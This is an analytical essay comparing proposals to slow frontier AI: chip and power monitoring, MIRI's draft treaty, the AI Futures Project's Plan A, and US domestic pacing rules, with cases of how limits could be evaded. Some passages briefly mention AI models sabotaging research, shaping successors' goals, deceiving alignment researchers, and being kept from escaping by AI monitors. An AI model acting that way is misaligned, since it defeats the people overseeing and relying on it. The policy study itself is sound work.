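AI companies worry that inspectors would steal their models. The network monitor gives inspectors only hashes, and the chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari use don't include the content of the work. Physical sensors are a more serious concern. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design, its weights and even users' text. A sensor that takes millions of readings a second could therefore also be used to spy. A single meter for a whole site, which needs only two readings a second, should reveal far less.

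Security experts may also object that every monitoring tool is another way into the system. The June text addresses this by not directing Commerce to require anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. Leaving out kill switches prevents a hacker or a hostile government from using them to turn off a country's data centers, but the Act could then be used only to locate a forbidden run, not to stop it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Nobody has built a prototype of such shared control over training runs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and it is unclear what should happen when one of the parties does not respond.

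Host countries have reason to complain about unequal treatment. The Act would let the US government track chips in Johor but would require nothing of data centers in Virginia, although the United States has far more AI compute than any other country. Malaysia might accept this in return for easier access to chips, and the June text calls for Commerce to consider looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. China would have much less reason to accept it. A system that sends its data to an American company could not verify a US–Chinese agreement unless Chinese inspectors had equivalent access to American sites.

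## Two draft agreements for slowing AI

Researchers have written two detailed proposals for an agreement between the United States and China. The first is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty text with commentary published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. It aims to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone, anywhere, builds such a system with present methods.

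The other design is a scenario called *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published in July 2026. It describes year by year how the two governments might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls its recommended course Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, summarizes the aim as going as fast as possible without compromising on safety.

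| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | US and China lead; the aim is every country | US and China first; others join later |
| Training | Banned above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; needs approval above 10<sup>22</sup> | A temporary pause, then a shared ceiling on capability |
| Further training of older models | Banned above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Same pause and ceiling |
| Chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must be in monitored sites | All chips that can be found go to jointly audited sites |
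| Monitors | A joint technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors | Each country's auditors in the other's data centers |
| Existing models | May keep running | May keep running |
| Changing the limits | Both countries must agree, except for 30-day emergency changes | Both raise the ceiling at the same rate and time |
| Violations | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, then "Protective Actions" | Each country can destroy the other's compute |

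MIRI's thresholds are low. Its training ban starts at a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of California's. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, have a combined TPP of 253,184, about 2% of the limit in the US rule on rentals. Countries would have 120 days to register and begin monitoring every cluster larger than this. Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

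Plan A starts with each country declaring its chips and the whole world pausing new training runs, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. In the early 2030s, the two governments let companies train stronger models again. In the mid-2030s, they pause again, with models at the level of the best human experts, and spend up to ten years using those models to work on alignment. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would still do the training.

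### Starting inside the United States

A month after the scenario, members of the same group proposed rules that Washington could adopt alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four options:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. Companies could, for example, have to spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, with the code and results of that research made public.
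3. A limit on the models that companies may use to automate AI research. The group's best guess is that a model should have finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A maximum level of risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month, which independent assessors would estimate.

The second option leaves 5 percent of a company's compute for everything else. OpenAI spent about half of its compute on research and training in 2025, so the cut would be drastic for a company like that. But if the company's total compute grew tenfold, 5 percent of it would equal half of the original total. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

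The nine-month wait is at least three times as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth option ideal, because companies could advance whenever they had a strong safety case. But their example figure of 1 percent risk a month is very high. It compounds to 11 percent a year (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup> = 0.114), or 45 percent if five companies each ran that risk independently. A government would need a far lower figure, and nobody can yet estimate such small risks reliably. Lifland and colleagues concede that the assessments are subjective, which makes this option the most vulnerable to government malice or incompetence.

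The first two options depend on auditors being able to distinguish one use of compute from another. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a figure such as the share of compute used for inference is too coarse to expose covert development. This limitation may matter less for a pause inside American companies, because the auditors would also have access to staff and code.

### A rented cluster in Malaysia

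In the hypothetical rental, a company with a Chinese parent trains a model on 16,000 chips that a Singapore operator runs in Malaysia. If the chips are H100s running at 40 percent utilization, the training run reaches MIRI's monitoring threshold in 26 minutes and the threshold for its ban in 43 hours.

Suppose all four countries have joined MIRI's agreement. Article V requires Malaysia to declare the site, and Article VII places its chips under continuous monitoring. Under Article IV, the tenant's run cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, approve it in writing. The inspectors would see the code and data, and either could refuse. Malaysia, Singapore and China would each also have a duty to stop a forbidden run. This is far more control than any government has over such a rental today.

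If Malaysia stayed out, the inspectors would have no right to enter. China would still have to forbid the run, since the tenant's parent company is in its jurisdiction, and Singapore could still act against the operator. Article VI would also cut off new chips, because members deny sales to non-members by default. A run already under way would be harder to stop if China chose to ignore it. The United States would have to detect the run through its own intelligence, then use sanctions or force to end it.

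Under Plan A, the two governments would want the chips at an audited site, in Malaysia or elsewhere. During the first pause, auditors would check that nobody was training models on them. Later, the tenant could train a model up to the shared ceiling. But the plan's first steps bind only the United States and China, and moving the chips out of Malaysia would need Malaysia's consent or a lot of pressure.

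The August proposals would not apply to this run because they cover only American companies. If OpenAI rented the same cluster, its auditors could count the chips as part of its compute, wherever the cluster was.

### A released model outside the agreement

Suppose a firm in a non-member state downloads an open-weight model and trains it further. For models that predate the agreement, MIRI sets a strict limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training. Cursor used about 170 times that much compute to turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2. Training R1 from V3 took DeepSeek about 5 percent of V3's compute, or roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by MIRI's estimate for V3, so it would have been just over the limit.

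The limit does not bind a firm in a non-member state. If the firm rents chips in a member state, inspectors there must approve any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, whoever the customer is. If it owns its chips, members can only watch from outside, refuse it replacement chips and put pressure on its government. They might well not notice. Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than about 100 chips are quite difficult to find.

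There is also a gap inside the member states. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, so they conclude that reaching the banned level of training on unmonitored chips would be impractical. But the same chips would reach the 10<sup>23</sup> limit for older models in 73 days, so a small company could break that rule without owning enough chips to need monitoring. A lower cluster limit would narrow the gap but make the search for chips harder. A chain of firms is less of a problem than under the EU's rules, because each firm would need approval at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

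Plan A keeps new models in monitored data centers and lets people everywhere use them from there, so nobody outside would have new weights to modify. Older open models would still be available. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objects that the plan makes new research public, which people could use to make those older models dangerous. A reply addressed the reader's other points but left this one unanswered. The weakness is serious because people in countries with no inspectors could get both the old weights and the research.

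### States that stay outside

MIRI's draft rewards membership by allowing only members to own or make AI chips, under supervision. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to follow the United States and China, and would sanction the rest. They take the draft's structure partly from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 parties but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring weapons. They acknowledge that such a record is not good enough if one superintelligence anywhere would be fatal, so they add Article XII, which lets members take "drastic actions" before a project succeeds.

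The draft bases that power on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. Article 51 is a poor fit because it refers to a state that suffers an armed attack, and a company training a model has not attacked anyone. Members could argue that waiting would be suicidal, but a state whose data center they had bombed would be unlikely to accept that, and a nuclear-armed state might retaliate.

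Taiwan, the main producer of advanced AI chips, could not easily sign. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the treaty. This precedent fits better because the diplomatic obstacle is the same. But Taiwan would give up much more under the AI agreement, because it could cap the output of the island's most important industry.

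Astral Codex Ten underrates the host countries when it calls the participation of other countries in Plan A "a nice gesture" on the grounds that none of them can do much with AI. The hosts' chips could in principle handle more than 100 frontier-sized runs at once for developers who rented them. The two governments would gain influence as those chips wore out, which one commenter on the scenario estimates would take about five years, but until then they would need the hosts' cooperation.

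### Secret projects

Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips through sales records, power use and inspections. In its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has around 200 million. Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Records are not that good yet. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips have no known owner. If each were about as powerful as an H100, they would make up roughly 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Production is growing so fast that this share should shrink by 2029, if inspectors track every new chip from the factory. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share. Half a million H100s could complete a training run of about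 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the compute used to train Grok 4.

How much that matters depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. Under Plan A the permitted models keep improving on far more chips, so a hidden project of this size would probably stay behind. Under MIRI's ban nobody may train above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass that in three days. A strict limit therefore gives cheaters more to gain. One of the scenario's authors makes this argument against Plan S, the scenario's long and complete pause, saying that a secret project with 100,000 chips gains little while others advance but might gain a great deal while they are paused.

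A commenter replies that governments frightened enough to accept a complete pause would be too frightened to cheat, and puts the chance that spies would expose a hidden project above 70 percent. That may be right about a government that fears its own AI, but it is less convincing about one that fears a rival's AI more, since a 30 percent chance of success could look attractive. *Additional research for Plan A*, a later post by the Plan A team, reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

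MIRI's main tool against suspected sites is the challenge inspection, in which a country must open a site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues model it on the Chemical Weapons Convention but change the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the draft, it needs the consensus of a council that starts with two members, the United States and China, so either could block any inspection of its own territory. The rule is therefore weakest against the two countries most able to cheat, although a refusal would look incriminating, and each country would still have its own intelligence services and the permanent inspectors at declared sites.

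### Falling compute needs

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the agreement's limits would have to fall just as fast to go on preventing the same models:

| Years after the start | FLOP limit with the same effect | Largest unmonitored cluster with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 H100s |
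| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.2 |

After two and a half years, inspectors would have to look for single H100s. Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly below the compute used for strong models from August 2025, to leave a margin. After sixteen months at that rate, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be about as good as one that took 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in August 2025. That is more than they think DeepSeek-R1 used. R1 is far behind the current frontier, so the limit would still hold developers back, but the margin is mostly gone.

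A limit on nuclear material stays effective for decades because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs doesn't fall by two-thirds every year. An AI agreement modeled on nuclear safeguards needs a quick way to tighten its limits. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can tighten them immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A deadlock would restore the old limits, which would become steadily more permissive.

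Existing models are a newer difficulty. Scher and colleagues allow them to keep running because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence by doing research. That reasoning is harder to defend now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code and has nearly doubled the pace at which the company's models improve. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that an agreement made once models could do such research would also have to control what models are used for, which requires more intrusive monitoring. The nine-month wait in the August proposals is one such control. Companies can also get better results by giving a finished model more compute for each answer, which could undermine limits on training, according to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*.

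### Limits on research

MIRI's draft responds to falling compute needs by restricting the research that causes them. Article VIII covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient chips, and ways to train outside monitored sites. A technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must forbid. Nobody could fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Google's work on DiLoCo would probably fall under the article, as would the network behind Covenant-72B. Each participant in that network needed eight B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents, which is already more than the cluster limit. Medical, robotics and other specialized research could continue.

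Enforcement may be easier than it sounds. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview these researchers and track their employment. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

The draft cites American nuclear secrecy as a precedent, under which information about weapons is classified from the moment somebody produces it. The courts have not settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. AI methods are also far more widely known than bomb designs were in 1946. The draft also cites export controls on cryptography, but the US government relaxed those in 1996, after the methods had spread anyway. Those controls are better evidence that such a rule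 can delay research than that it can stop it.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. It would make companies publish their methods, so none could hide a breakthrough and each would have less reason to fund research that rivals could copy. Most progress would then come from adding chips, which inspectors can count. Critics reply that open publication is how AI advanced so quickly. According to a commenter who interviewed Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, Dean has conceded that most of the slowdown must come from regulation rather than openness alone.

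Another commenter doubts that regulators could manage it. In a hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a smoother product, and rivals copy the technique before overworked American officials realize that it made the models smarter. The commenter thinks such a system could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two. Even with that slowdown, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about 42 percent a year, and the 16-chip limit would shrink to a single chip in five years.

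A breakthrough that needs little compute would be the worst case for both designs. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that such discoveries have been rare and the plan gives no reason to expect more of them. For Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the open question is whether important improvements can be found in small experiments or show up only at large scale. If they show up only at large scale, a limit on chips also slows research, and MIRI's ban on publishing matters less. If small experiments are enough, Plan A has little protection against such improvements.

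### Control of the monitoring body

The Executive Council in MIRI's draft starts with two members, China and the United States, which fund the technical body and appoint its head. The technical body must give both countries everything it learns, including other members' declarations and inspection results. It could also require devices that let the council switch chips off remotely. China and the United States can veto each other, but countries such as Malaysia or Brazil would have no veto over either.

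The draft by Scher and colleagues is closer to a Cold War arms treaty between two powers than to the nuclear inspection system, although it also subjects the rest of the world to inspection. They compare its council to the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members, drawn from every region. A larger council would be fairer but slower, and delay would be dangerous when limits have to fall every year. Letting other members vote on inspections and sanctions, but not on emergency changes to the thresholds, would address part of the unfairness.

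The proposal's defense of this design is that a race would concentrate power more, because the first company to build an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a good reply to someone who prefers the race, but it doesn't justify choosing a council of two over a council of ten.

Plan A has a different weakness. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how each government could see and destroy the other's compute but includes no procedure for making decisions. The ceiling rises only when both governments agree, so they would need a way to settle whether a model was safe enough. Without one, a disagreement over a test score could end with each government threatening the other's data centers.

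A reader of the announcement sees a domestic version of the problem, because a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take over its AI companies. Such takeovers would make the deal easier to enforce and put the models under the direct control of two governments.

### When to lift the limits

Scher and colleagues would keep their ban until researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed that their methods worked. Before lifting it, governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the technology. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open. They think five years might not be enough, and prefer an agreement that could last for decades but end early to one that would have to be extended.

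Plan A expects any agreement to break down eventually. Astral Codex Ten points to the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals for a few decades, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left little more than two years after it took effect. If an agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. A government that expects a collapse should use the time before it, so Plan A calls for continuing to build stronger models to help with alignment.

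MIRI's researchers consider that a gamble, because models weak enough to be safe may not solve the problem quickly, and those strong enough to solve it may deceive the people who rely on them. Plan A would confine its models to guarded data centers and have other AI systems monitor them. That would help prevent the models from escaping, but people would still have to judge whether the models' alignment research was honest.

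One commenter proposes destroying chip factories and their equipment so that a collapse of the agreement would be less dangerous. Rebuilding would take an estimated 10 to 20 years, during which governments could negotiate again. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. It would cost much more at the start, and governments would have to give up an industry they are competing to build. The only way to learn whether they would accept this is to ask them.

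### Domestic rules first, or China first

The scenario puts the agreement with China before serious domestic rules. Lifland and colleagues now think the reverse order may be better. The US government could impose a pause on American companies today with little preparation, whereas Plan A's verification equipment would take one to two years to develop. They also expect American rules to slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill and fewer advances to steal. They still want to move to an international agreement as early as possible.

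Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. The two estimates conflict only if China can keep advancing at the same speed without American models to learn from. mtslive notes that people sometimes argue both that China would overtake the United States if it paused and that Chinese progress depends on American models.

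People who want an agreement with China first can point to American politics. Trump has rejected slowing AI because he believes it would help China, and a joint limit would address that concern better than a unilateral one. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of the danger does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds or who inspects military sites. Plan A predicts that China would accept because it is behind and would welcome an enforced tie, but Washington would have to concede that tie.

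MIRI's researchers differ, at least in emphasis, on whether to start with smaller steps. The treaty paper includes a staged version that begins with transparency and builds up to the full ban. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the institute's leaders. The draft's notes advise against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. If the notes are right about the danger, a small step is worth taking only if it speeds up the next one.

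Auditing American companies' compute and measuring their models would give Washington evidence to show Beijing and practice in collecting it. These steps would barely reduce the American lead, while a long pause would reduce it much more. A government that doubted China's restraint could therefore begin with audits and a delay on automated research, and make stricter measures depend on what China did. In the meantime, IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification. Neither government would have to trust the other to start that work, and both of the larger designs depend on it.
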